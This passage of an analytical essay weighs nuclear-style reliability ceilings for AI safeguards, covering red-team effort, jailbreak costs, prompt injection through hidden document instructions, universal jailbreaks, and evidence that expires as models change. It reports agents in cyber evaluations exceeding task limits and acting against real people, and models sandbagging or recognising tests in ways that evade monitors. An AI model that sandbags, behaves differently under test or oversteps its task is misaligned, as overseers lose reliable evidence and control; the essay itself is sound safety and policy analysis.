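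Another option is to withhold a capability. An agent that has no means of transferring money cannot make a fraudulent payment, however badly its classifiers perform. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, though the model might still piece the information together from other sources. A credit of 10^-1 for this barrier would represent a 90% chance that the model lacks the knowledge. The expected number of unprotected demands would fall from 100 a year to 10, but the actual number would be either close to zero or still 100, because a model that has the knowledge has it for every request. A regulator concerned with the worst outcome should not treat this barrier as equivalent to one that reliably stops nine requests in ten.

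Physical supply controls work at a later stage. Instructions for making a weapon are much less useful to someone who cannot buy the materials. A supplier's check of the buyer doesn't rely on the conversation with the assistant, so wording that fools a classifier will not help the buyer pass it. But the developer does not run the check, and needs evidence from the supplier before it can claim any credit. Supply controls also do nothing about harms that need no materials, such as fraud or cyberattacks.

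The boundary of the group would be contentious, because any layer outside it can multiply the credit again. A useful test is whether the layer relies on the same information and the same kind of judgement as the others. A language model that monitors accounts by rereading users' requests would belong inside the group. A fixed limit on requests per account would not. An identity check would also fall outside, even if it uses a trained model to compare a face with a passport photograph, because the wording of a harmful request is unlikely to make that model fail.

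A group ceiling also gives the developer no reason within the safety case to keep all three layers if one classifier can receive the full 10^-2 credit alone. Removing the other two would do little harm if the layers miss nearly the same requests, but with only 10% shared failures, the removal would increase unprotected demands from 10 a year to 100. A regulator could avoid this by giving one layer less credit than the group, for example 10^-1 for a single learned layer and 10^-2 for a set of at least three.

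### Does a group ceiling undervalue real diversity?

The rule treats three nearly identical classifiers the same as three layers that have little in common. If the developer's layers shared only 1% of their failures, they would let through about one request a year, but the developer would have to assume 100 in the safety case. It might then withhold a useful model or pay for barriers it doesn't need.

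There is evidence that diversity can help. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs whose developers use different methods. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, different methods lower the probability that several versions fail together. The reason is that the variance in the formula gives way to a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other:

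P(both fail) = (average of θ for method A) × (average of θ for method B) + covariance.

If an input's difficulty for one method is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, the covariance is zero and multiplying the two failure probabilities is correct. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and both methods fail together less often than independence predicts.

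Nuclear specialists have raised a similar objection to pessimistic assumptions about software. Enzinna and colleagues warn that an unrealistic figure for common-cause failures can hide the value of design features that prevent them, though they supply the equipment and so have an interest in the argument. A research report for ONR, based on workshops in 2022, records a debate about whether analysts should assume that identical copies of a program always fail together. Participants knew of cases in which one software channel had failed alone. The report still recommends the assumption as the most straightforward approach in most cases.

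The objection shows that the ceiling will sometimes be wrong, but a regulator can't use it to tell when. According to Ashmore and colleagues, diversity is hard to measure in aviation, as it is in the nuclear industry, so aircraft developers usually treat it as protection on top of their other measures. Knight and Leveson's programs also suggest that looking at how developers work is not enough. Students at two universities, using different computers, wrote a pair of programs in which one failed on every input where the other did.

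Evidence about the particular set of layers could justify more credit. The most direct evidence is a test of the whole set on representative harmful requests, which doesn't require assuming that the layers are independent. Supporting 10^-3 takes 4,603 such requests, and a developer whose safeguards stopped all of them would have a good case for that much group credit.

A smaller test can expose strong dependence before the developer makes that effort. The developer can let blocked requests continue and record what every layer would have done. Suppose it does this for 1,000 harmful requests, and each layer misses about ten. If two layers are independent, the chance that they share even one miss is about 10%. If 1% of requests are hard for every layer, as in the illustration, they will share about eight. But if the test finds no shared misses, it shows only that the joint pfd is below about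 5 × 10^-3 at 99% confidence, which is far above the 10^-4 that multiplication gives for two layers.

The developer can also support the claim with an analysis of what the layers have in common. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the software development environment would do little to prevent the faults that make programs fail together. Changing the supplier of a classifier may also be a minor difference. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. The case would be stronger if the layers used different information, for example if one checked the request and another checked only the actions an agent is about to take.

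Such evidence can justify moderate increases in credit but not a return to 10^-6. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. Showing that joint failures are as rare as multiplication predicts takes as many tests as showing the low failure rate directly, so the developer would again need the 4.6 million tests that multiplication was supposed to avoid.

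## Can a failure rate describe a safeguard that someone is trying to defeat?

The most serious objection to borrowing nuclear ceilings for AI safeguards is that a pfd describes a system together with a stable set of demands, and an attacker chooses the demands after seeing how the system responds. In a reactor, pipes leak and pumps stop for reasons unrelated to the protection software, so a hidden bug does not make the conditions that trigger it any more common. But people who want harmful help from an AI model can try one request after another, keep what works and pass it on.

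The objection applies to people who keep trying after the model refuses. They may be few, but they probably include those most determined to do serious harm. Ordinary users who ask for something harmful do so in their own words and give up when the model refuses, so a developer can measure a pfd for them by testing.

### What persistence does to a small failure rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

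1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 10^-4 and n = 46,050, the result is 99%. This is the testing formula applied to an attacker. An attacker who makes as many attempts as a tester needs to support a claim of 10^-4 at 99% confidence has a 99% chance of defeating, at least once, a safeguard that only just meets the claim.

A reactor with one demand every ten years would take about 460,000 years to meet 46,050 demands. A program that sends a request every ten seconds would send that many in just over five days. Account bans are supposed to prevent this. If the developer closes each account after 50 suspicious requests, each account has about a 0.5% chance of success, and the attacker needs about 920 accounts to reach 99%. Against such an attacker, the limit on attempts and the difficulty of opening a new account matter as much as the pfd.

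Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can make an estimated success rate too high or too low. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries at prompt injection succeed about half the time. That would happen if every try had a 7% chance of success, or if half of the attackers had a method that worked at once and the others never succeeded. After 100 tries, the success rate would be 99.9% in the first case but still only 50% in the second. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than a constant 7% chance would suggest. A success rate measured over ten tries is therefore a poor guide to the rate over 100 without evidence of how success grows with effort.

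Successes can also be repeated, by the same attacker or by anyone who learns the method. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 harmful requests a year and its safeguards together have a pfd of 10^-4, so that about one request a year gets a harmful answer. Then someone publishes a bypass that works nine times in ten, and 1% of the harmful requests start to use it. The expected number of harmful answers rises to

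100 × 0.9 + 9,900 × 10^-4 ≈ 91 a year.

The pfd is now about 0.009, roughly ninety times higher, although nobody has changed the safeguards. If every harmful request used the bypass, the pfd would be 0.9.

A ceiling that limited credit to 10^-2 would require the developer to assume 100 harmful answers a year, which would cover the actual number only if no more than about 1.1% of harmful requests use the bypass. The developer can't tell from its test results whether that share will be 1% or 50%, because it depends on how fast the bypass spreads and how soon the developer closes it.

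### Where nuclear regulators put sabotage

Nuclear regulators avoid the problem by dealing with sabotage separately. ONR warns its inspectors that complexity makes protection computers more vulnerable to cyber-attack, and the guide that contains the 10^-4 limit has an appendix on the subject. The appendix lists protective measures but no failure probability. Under these measures, operators should choose equipment that is not vulnerable where they reasonably can, and avoid connecting a safety system to anything outside the site. They should also control access to the hardware and software, screen the people who have it, scan incoming files and, where practicable, run penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

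ONR has security principles as well as safety principles, and separate regulations require an approved security plan for each nuclear site. An operator can write a security case, which inspectors judge against both sets of principles. The safety class of each computer helps the operator decide which computers to protect most, so the level of protection depends largely on how much harm a successful attack could do.

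The method for estimating the pfd is also poorly suited to sabotage, because testers draw demands in proportion to how often they occur in service, and a saboteur's actions have no such frequency. This implies that the 10^-4 limit covers only accidental failures. A regulator who applied it to a classifier under attack would be using it for a purpose it doesn't serve in a nuclear plant.

The nuclear solution does not transfer easily to AI either. A saboteur has to get into the plant or its network before doing any harm, so isolation is a strong defence. Someone who attacks a public AI assistant is a customer, using the same text box as every other customer. The developer can check identities and limit the number of requests, but it cannot isolate the safeguard from the people who want to defeat it.

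Isolation is more useful when the model itself causes the trouble. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that agents OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one of the institute's own cyber evaluations, in which agents went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people.

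AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before it resumed most of its testing, it tightened control of the agents' internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs tasks and their surroundings. The approach resembles nuclear security in that all three changes limit what an agent can reach or how long it can go unnoticed, and none depends on an estimate of how often an agent will misbehave.

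### A safety case that measures effort

A developer with a public assistant needs another way to argue that its safeguards are good enough against attackers. Clymer and colleagues base their safety case on the time an attacker would have to spend. Their developer is hypothetical and their parameters are examples, so the paper tests no real safeguard, but it shows what a complete argument would need.

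Their attacker is a novice, a person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. An attempt counts if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer wants to show that the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a threshold T, which it could measure in deaths or financial damage a year.

The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts on the threat have written to cover each stage of the route to harm. The team that builds the safeguards does not see these requests. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer as many as they can. They may rephrase requests, split them up and take them in any order, which gives them more freedom than a real novice would have. They can also use any resource that a novice could, including the internet and a cash budget. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests answered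 against hours spent.

Account bans would interrupt the red-teaming, so the developer adds time to a red-teamer's total whenever the system would have banned them. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team cannot try. The developer then combines all the curves and extends them into a smooth trend.

### From hours to harm

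An "uplift model" converts the hours into risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), and the distribution f(t) of the time that novices are willing to invest. They also estimate p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R with no assistant and again with the protected assistant. The difference between them is the uplift, and it has to stay below T. (The published formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected one, apparently a misprint.)

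The model uses the red-team results to adjust the success curve. A novice who sends Q requests a day to an assistant without safeguards needs r/Q days to get r answers. With safeguards, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. Once they have the r answers, their chance of success is the same as it would be without safeguards. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by making some novices give up before they have what they need.

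Suppose that ten novices a year make an attempt, and that each needs 60 answers at three a day. A novice who gets all 60 has a 5% chance of success, and one who gets fewer has none. Without any assistant, there would be 0.01 successes a year. All these figures are invented.

| Time spent on evasion | Total days needed | Novices who last that long | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
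| None (no safeguards) | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 20 days | 40 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.115 |
| 40 days | 60 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

If T were equivalent to 0.05 extra successes a year, the developer could release the assistant with safeguards that take 40 days to evade but not with safeguards that take 20. If the red team's hours were overestimated by a factor of two, the uplift would be almost three times as large and the decision would be reversed. The result also depends on how many novices keep trying for 60 days instead of 40, which no red-team exercise can measure.

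### Watching for collapse after release

Far more people can attack a model after release than before it, and some of them will share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing while the assistant is in use. Red-teamers look for new weaknesses and for bypasses that others have published or put up for sale, and the developer updates its estimate of E(r). If the predicted risk exceeds T, the developer has one month to improve its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. The one-month period is arbitrary and represents the time a real developer would need.

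To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated the worst case, in which novices start their attempts at random times and, at a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak makes every safeguard useless. Risk then rises quickly and eventually levels off at a higher rate. With the example parameters, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who reacted within one month would have time to spare.

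This check is the strongest part of the safety case because it depends on attempts being slow and the developer being quick, rather than on the safeguards being reliable. A regulator could test the developer's speed by asking it to run drills, which the paper already recommends.

### Weak points of the example

The uplift model has six assumptions and the simulation has three more. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the six are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk.

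The simulation assumes that a released jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt, but news that the safeguards have failed might encourage people who would otherwise not have tried. If the number of attempts tripled, the risk per year would eventually triple too, and the three-month margin would shrink. The uplift model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. An assistant that suggested an easier plan, or kept a discouraged novice going, would add risk that the model leaves out.

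If attempts are not independent, successes may come in clusters, but their expected number is the same as long as each attempt's probability of success is estimated correctly. A shared bypass changes those probabilities, and the continuing red-team work is meant to detect that.

Much of the evidence is expert judgement about whether the requests are representative, how many attempts there will be and how long novices persist. The estimated risk is proportional to a and D, so estimating ten attempts a year when there are really 100 makes it ten times too low, however good the red team is. Engineers who test a reactor computer face a similar problem in estimating how often faults occur, but they can start from operating records, which are much more extensive than records of attempts at large-scale harm.

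The standard for red-teamers may also be too low. The developer has to show that its red-teamers are more competent on average than individual novices. But if people share what they find, the time a novice needs to evade the safeguard depends on the best attacker who publishes, and that person may be far better than anyone on the red team.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that overly conservative estimates could lead developers to raise false alarms. They limit the argument to harms that take many requests over days or weeks. If a few answers were enough to cause harm, the developer probably could not react in time, and the researchers leave that case as an open problem.

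### How much effort safeguards require

A few measurements of evasion effort exist, but they are hard to compare. The best known come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. AISI compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert got past the safeguards of one in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The other took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

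The comparison is evidence that developers can make safeguards harder to defeat, but it is weak evidence of a trend, because it covers only two models and both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI usually found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas, and simple, widely known attacks still defeated some recent systems. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences. In data from a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack, so the next model will not necessarily be harder to defeat than the last.

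AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This is close to the worst case that Clymer and colleagues simulate. The pfd against someone who has such a jailbreak is therefore close to 1, whatever the developer measured for ordinary users.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore comes from a version that may differ from the one customers received.

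The research group FAR.AI measures effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports testing four leading models under identical conditions and finding that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives costs of about $58 and $278 for finding a universal jailbreak with the group's own toolkit.

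The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, because the testers stopped without success. It is less than half of the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues give a novice, so a safety case for that novice could not rely on the leaderboard alone. The $58 would be a small part of the same budget. However, both figures are for an attacker who already has the toolkit and knows how to use it, so they would be too low for most novices.

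### When a model can recognise a test

Failure rates and effort figures from testing apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. AISI notes that models can sometimes tell testing from real use. If a model refused more carefully when it detected a test, its safeguards would look better than they are.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. If it does so in a share s of test cases, then

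measured pfd = s × (pfd when it recognises a test) + (1 − s) × (pfd in use).

Suppose the pfd is 10^-4 when the model recognises a test and 10^-2 in use. If it recognises nine tests in ten (s = 0.9), the measured pfd is about 1.1 × 10^-3, roughly a ninth of the real one. If it recognises every test, the measured pfd is a hundredth of the real one, and more such tests will make the developer more confident in the wrong number. A developer who could show that s was no more than 0.9 could multiply the measured pfd by ten to get a conservative estimate. As s approaches 1, the multiplier needed grows without limit.

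Capability tests have the same weakness. If a model deliberately did badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer would underestimate how much help an unprotected version could give. In the uplift model, p(t) would be too low, and the risk would look acceptable even if the red team had measured the safeguards perfectly.

AISI found that some models can sandbag when testers instruct them to, sometimes subtly enough to deceive automated monitors. It had not seen a model do so unprompted during its tests. However, its detection methods may be less reliable for larger models and harder tasks. In small models, probes that read the model's internal activity worked well at every level of task difficulty, while monitors that read only its outputs and written reasoning did worse as tasks got harder. When AISI tried a larger model on a more complex task, both methods lost accuracy,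 partly because a deliberate failure is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake.

Clymer and colleagues argue that a model recognising that it is being tested is not a serious problem for their hypothetical assistant. The model would need a hidden goal that helping a novice cause harm would serve, which they consider unlikely. They also doubt that language models can fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. The argument about goals is fairly strong where the danger comes from the user, but weaker for an agent's own actions, since a model with a hidden goal would have a direct reason to behave well only during tests. The argument about ability dates from 2025 and needs rechecking for every new generation of models.

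The problem is also smaller for some safeguards. A separate classifier that only sorts requests has little scope to pursue a goal, and a developer can test it on requests from real use. Fixed limits on what an agent may do work the same way whether or not the agent recognises a test. A regulator could therefore reasonably reduce the credit for refusal training but not for permission limits.

### Naming the attacker

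A regulator who still wanted a ceiling could define it for a specific attacker and budget. The claim would then be that a novice with $30,000 has at most, say, a 10% chance of defeating the safeguard, rather than that the safeguard fails on one request in 10,000. One attacker's whole campaign would count as a single demand, so the number of tries would no longer distort the figure.

This claim is much harder to support than a low pfd per request. If each attempt cost ten cents, $30,000 would pay for 300,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the pfd per attempt could be no higher than about 3.5 × 10^-7 to keep the chance of any success below 10%. A safeguard with a pfd of 10^-4, the lowest that British regulators credit to a reactor computer, would almost certainly fail at least once.

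The developer can test the claim by giving red-teamers the stated budget. For 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10% per attacker, 44 independent red-teamers would each have to spend $30,000 without success, for a total of about $1.3 million, which a large developer could afford. For a failure probability of at most 1%, it would need 459 red-teamers and nearly $14 million, and it would struggle to find that many skilled people who did not all use the same methods. This suggests a ceiling of about 10^-1 per stated attacker for testing alone, which is far less credit than the figures for ordinary users might imply.

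An attacker's stated budget also goes out of date, because the same money buys more each year. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building and expected to withstand every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, without the guardrails of the public version, broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The test measured hacking rather than evasion of an AI safeguard, but attackers can use such models for much of the work that used to require hired experts. According to Engadget, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A ceiling that assumes an attacker with a given budget would therefore also need a date and an expiry.

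Shared bypasses are harder to deal with. A novice who finds a published bypass benefits from what someone else spent to find it. The relevant sum is therefore what the best-funded person willing to publish might spend, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Capping the effort a developer can claim

A regulator could instead cap the evasion effort that a developer can claim, without capping failure rates. Safety cases like the example by Clymer and colleagues already use hours, so developers would not have to produce a new number. The cap would also change decisions, because the hours are used to calculate the uplift that is compared with a threshold. In the invented example above, a developer who measured 40 days of evasion but could claim only 20 would have to report an uplift of 0.115 successes a year instead of 0.04, and could not release the assistant without another barrier.

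The cap could reasonably be based on test effort. If red-teamers work for 1,000 hours without success, and success is equally likely in every hour, the developer can claim with 99% confidence that the average time to a success is at least 217 hours. At that confidence, it cannot claim 1,000 hours, or the 10,000 that someone might get by extrapolating a smooth curve. Limiting credit to the effort tested, with a discount for confidence, would prevent this kind of extrapolation without anyone having to choose an arbitrary number of hours.

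The number of attackers matters too. If people around the world spent 10,000 hours a month trying to defeat the safeguards, an average of 217 hours per success would mean about 46 successes a month. So a figure that looks reassuring for one novice can still mean frequent failures worldwide.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets a minimum level of resistance, while a cap limits how much credit a developer gets for doing better. *AI Security Leaderboard* warns that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model, and FAR.AI plans to revise the standard periodically. The two rules could work together. The minimum would exclude safeguards that someone can defeat for $58, and the cap would limit claims for safeguards that nobody has yet defeated.

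Finding a bypass can take far longer than using one, and an effort cap does not account for this difference. After someone publishes a bypass, the evasion time for everybody else falls from 20 days to almost nothing, and the capped figure is as wrong as the uncapped one. The 10-minute result at AISI shows how little time an attacker may need when a weakness is already public. An effort cap is therefore defensible only for a developer that looks for published bypasses and can close them quickly.

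### Giving no credit at all

The strictest option is to assume a capable attacker will defeat the safeguards and to give them no numerical credit against such an attacker. American nuclear applicants similarly assume a common fault has disabled the protection software and show that the plant would still cope. An AI developer would have to show that the harm would be tolerable even if the attacker had the unprotected model. The developer could rely on barriers that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as access limits or the model's lack of the relevant capability.

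AISI's results support this for expert attackers, because its own team has defeated every system it tested. Assigning a pfd of 10^-2 or 10^-1 against such a team would be guesswork.

The drawback of a zero-credit rule is that good and bad safeguards get the same credit. A developer whose safeguards hold out for seven hours would gain nothing over one whose safeguards fail in ten minutes, and would have less reason to pay for the improvement. The rule would also ignore the benefit of delay. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

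It would also be too strict about safeguards against novices. Most people who want harmful help are not experts, and safeguards that an expert can defeat in a day may stop many novices. A regulator could allow limited credit against novices and none against experts. But this would work only while experts keep their methods private, because a novice with a published jailbreak can do nearly as much as the expert who found it.

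The collapse simulation lets a developer keep some credit for the delay. The developer assumes that the safeguards have failed completely, then shows that it would notice and respond before the harm became unacceptable. This claim depends on how long an attempt takes and how long the developer needs to react, and an inspector can check the reaction time by watching a drill. When a capable attacker needs weeks of help to cause harm, this may be the most defensible credit available. When an attacker needs only a few answers, the developer has no time to respond, and under a zero-credit rule it would have to withhold the capability or offer it only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

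## How long does the evidence last when the model keeps changing?

Test results apply to the version of a system that testers ran and the kinds of demand they tried. A reactor operator can keep both nearly constant for years. AI developers change the model, its instructions and its uses within months, and sometimes within days.

### One version, one set of tests

Modified software needs new evidence because the tested configuration has to match the one in service. ONR expects an analysis of how the change affects the safety functions, and tests of the new version on equipment identical to the installed computer. The rigour of this work depends on the system's class and the impact of the change. Corrections made after a poor result in the independent checks also require repeating some of those checks.

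The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software does not distinguish major from minor changes to the most important systems, because even a small change can affect safety if someone implements it wrongly. Whoever makes a change must list the software and data it affects, and reviewers who had no part in it examine the result. An audit before loading confirms that every item is the correct version. The program and its fixed data stay in read-only memory, so nobody can alter them while the system runs.

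Indirect changes matter too. An operator that switches to a new version of the compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, has to retest the software unless it can show that those instructions are unchanged.

For an AI assistant, the same rules would cover the model's weights, the classifiers and the scores at which they block a request, the tools the model can use, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation. If a developer replaced the model twice a year, the classifiers every month, the system prompt every two weeks and the tools every quarter, it would make 44 changes a year, or about one every eight days.

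These rates are invented, but published tests do go out of date quickly. FAR.AI's 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol does not carry over to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 predates several updates to that model's safeguards. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes daily retraining, so no version would last longer than a day.

### Retraining and continuous learning

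An impact analysis works when engineers can tell which parts of a program a change will affect. Adelard considers this infeasible for all but the simplest trained models. Even a change meant to fix one weakness therefore requires repeating all the tests, and usually the whole training process.

A system that keeps learning in operation has no fixed version to test. Its developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard concludes is probably infeasible in most cases. Its report therefore generally assumes that models stop learning before deployment. The conclusion is based on reasoning rather than failed attempts, and it allows for exceptions. For example, if a mechanical stop keeps a valve within safe settings, the model that moves the valve can keep learning without affecting safety.

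Freezing the model prevents it from adapting when its inputs change. Adelard warns that a model may then become less reliable while its users go on trusting it because of its early performance.

A classifier that the developer retrains every day falls between these cases. Each day's version is fixed, so the developer can test it before release, and 46,050 tests take only minutes to run.

Fresh requests are harder to find, because once the developer trains a classifier on the requests an earlier version missed, those requests no longer show how the classifier handles unfamiliar ones. Reusing one test set to choose between versions also weakens the evidence. Suppose ten versions each have a pfd of exactly 10^-4. Each has a 1% chance of passing all 46,050 tests, and if their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is almost 10%.

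### When a tenth of the demands change

Evidence can also expire while the safeguard stays the same. Suppose an input classifier has passed 46,050 representative tests, which support a pfd of 10^-4 at 99% confidence. The developer then lets the assistant read users' files, and a tenth of all harmful requests now arrive as instructions hidden in documents. The tests included nothing of this kind. In the worst case the classifier misses every hidden instruction, and the bound becomes

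0.9 × 10^-4 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

The failure probability that the evidence supports has risen from 10^-4 to about 10^-1, although nobody has changed the classifier. The classifier would probably recognise some of the hidden instructions, but the old tests cannot show how many.

The old tests still count for the nine-tenths of demands that have not changed, so the developer can restore the claim by testing only the new kind of demand.

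| Failure-free tests on the new kind of demand | Bound on the overall pfd, 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-1 |
| 46 | 10^-2 |
| 459 | 10^-3 |
| 4,603 | 10^-4 |

Full recovery takes about a tenth of the original number of tests, because the new kind of demand makes up a tenth of the total. This requires the developer to know that share and to draw the new tests at random from the new kind.

If the developer doesn't notice the change, the share of untested demands largely determines the worst case. If 1% of demands are of a new kind, the worst-case failure probability is about 10^-2. To keep a 10^-4 claim correct within a factor of two, the share must stay below one in 10,000, which hardly any developer of a general-purpose assistant could guarantee. A safety case with a credit of 10^-2 would still be correct if slightly less than 1% of demands changed in kind. This is a fairly strong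 argument for a low ceiling on reliability credit for AI safeguards. It applies less to reactors, because their demands come from physical faults that change little.

### What daily use can add

AI developers have one advantage over reactor operators, which is that their safeguards can face real demands far more often. The task force notes that a protection system may act so rarely that it provides little operating experience. A reactor with one demand every ten years would need about 4,600 years to accumulate the 459 demands that support a pfd of 10^-2. An assistant that receives 10,000 harmful requests a year would reach that number in about 17 days.

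The developer can also repair a safeguard quickly. The published bypass in the earlier example produced about 90 harmful answers a year, or one every four days. A developer who closed it within a day would probably prevent nearly all of them.

But each repair creates a new version, and the count of failure-free demands restarts from zero. The table assumes 10,000 harmful requests a year and no misses.

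| Time between versions | Harmful requests per version | Lowest pfd the record supports, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 27 | 0.16 |
| 1 week | 192 | 0.024 |
| 1 month | 833 | 0.0055 |
| 6 months | 5,000 | 0.0009 |

A service with a hundred times as many harmful requests could gather enough evidence in a day to support a pfd of about 0.002. A smaller service that retrains every day to close bypasses can't build a long record for any version.

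Nuclear operators face a similar conflict over security. ONR treats security updates as software modifications, and acknowledges that the process for approving updates is difficult to reconcile with fast-moving threats. It advises operators to choose security features that depend as little as practicable on updates. An AI developer who followed this advice would rely more on fixed permissions and account limits, and less on classifiers that need constant retraining.

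### When a record of use counts as evidence

Adelard's route map lists the use of operating experience as a research topic for every stage of introducing AI. The task force already sets conditions for crediting operating experience in ordinary software, and three of them are particularly important for AI safeguards.

First, the operator must show that the record omits no safety-significant faults. This is difficult for an AI safeguard, because a harmful request that gets through looks like any other answered request. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 1% of those, only one request in ten million is a miss. A review of a million random requests would find 0.1 misses on average, so finding none would prove almost nothing.

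A slower and more capable model could screen every conversation afterwards, but it would still miss anything that neither model recognises. The developer also has to check the apparent successes. If a classifier blocked 10,000 requests and 6,000 were false alarms, the record contains only 4,000 successful demands.

The record must also identify the system's version and configuration, and both must match the system for which the operator wants credit. An AI developer can label each logged request with the versions of the model, classifiers, system prompt and tools that handled it. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not know when these change. The task force describes the same problem with smart sensors, which contain small processors. A supplier may change the software, or replace a conventional sensor with a smart one, without the buyer knowing. Operators therefore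 have to confirm that the installed devices are the versions they assessed.

Finally, as with the warehouse vision model, the functions and the pattern of inputs must be the same as in the earlier installation. Experience counts only for functions that installation used, and where relevant the operator must report it separately for each operating mode. A year of chat would therefore provide little evidence for an agent that runs commands on a computer. Attackers also change their methods, so a month without known failures may mean only that nobody has published a bypass yet. A safeguard for ordinary users of a stable product could probably meet all these conditions with some effort, but a safeguard under deliberate attack would usually fail this last one.

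### Credit that expires with the version

The simplest rule would end the credit whenever the safeguard changes. The developer would return to a low default, such as the 3 × 10^-1 that ONR allows for a system without a robust justification, until it repeated the tests. An inspector could enforce the rule by comparing the version in use with the version in the test report.

Its main drawback is that a developer would lose credit by closing a bypass, and so might leave it open until the next planned release. A regulator could let the old credit continue for a few days after an urgent repair. This carries some risk, because retraining can introduce new errors, but leaving a known bypass open would often be worse.

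### Credit that carries over after a change analysis

Some changes cannot increase the pfd for the same demands. If the developer adds a rule that blocks more requests, or lowers the score at which a classifier blocks, the safeguard still blocks everything it blocked before. False alarms will increase, but the old evidence remains valid. ONR lets operators adjust trip settings in service within a range that the safety case supports, and an AI regulator could similarly approve a range of classifier settings.

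For a retrained classifier, the developer can compare the new version with the old one. Each request that the new version misses is one that the old version either missed too or caught. Therefore

pfd of new version ≤ pfd of old version + P(new version misses, given that the old version caught).

The developer can measure the last term by running the new version on harmful requests that the old version blocked. These are easier to find than missed requests because they are already in the logs. If the new version blocks 46,050 of them without a miss, the last term is below 10^-4. If the old version's pfd was also below 10^-4, the new version's is below 2 × 10^-4. This works only if the developer did not train the new version on these requests and they are still typical of current demands.

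The bound gets worse with each release, reaching 1.1 × 10^-3 after ten releases that are each compared only with the one before. Each step also has a 1% chance of error, so the overall confidence could be as low as 89%. The developer would therefore need to run a full set of fresh tests from time to time. A service that had logged only 459 suitable requests could show only that the last term was below 10^-2.

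### Credit that grows with monitored use

A regulator could also start every new safeguard at a low credit and raise it as the record grows. With no misses, 44 harmful requests would support a pfd of 10^-1 and 459 would support 10^-2. One miss would raise the number needed for 10^-2 to about 660. ONR expects a similar trial period for reactor computers, and gives 12 months as an example for on-site testing of a class 1 system before active commissioning. An AI developer could limit early access to customers whose identity it has checked, so that misses during the trial would do less harm.

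A developer with poor monitoring would find fewer misses and gain credit faster. To prevent this, the regulator could require the developer to insert known harmful requests into the traffic and report what share of the resulting misses its monitoring finds. If the monitoring finds only half, the developer should need twice as many clean demands for the same credit. The inserted requests would have to resemble real ones, or the monitoring would look better than it is.

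Credit also can't grow unless some evidence carries over when the model changes. If a safeguard received 10,000 harmful requests a year and lost its record every week, its use alone could not support a pfd below 0.024, however long it stayed in service.

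## Should regulators set ceilings for AI, and in what form?

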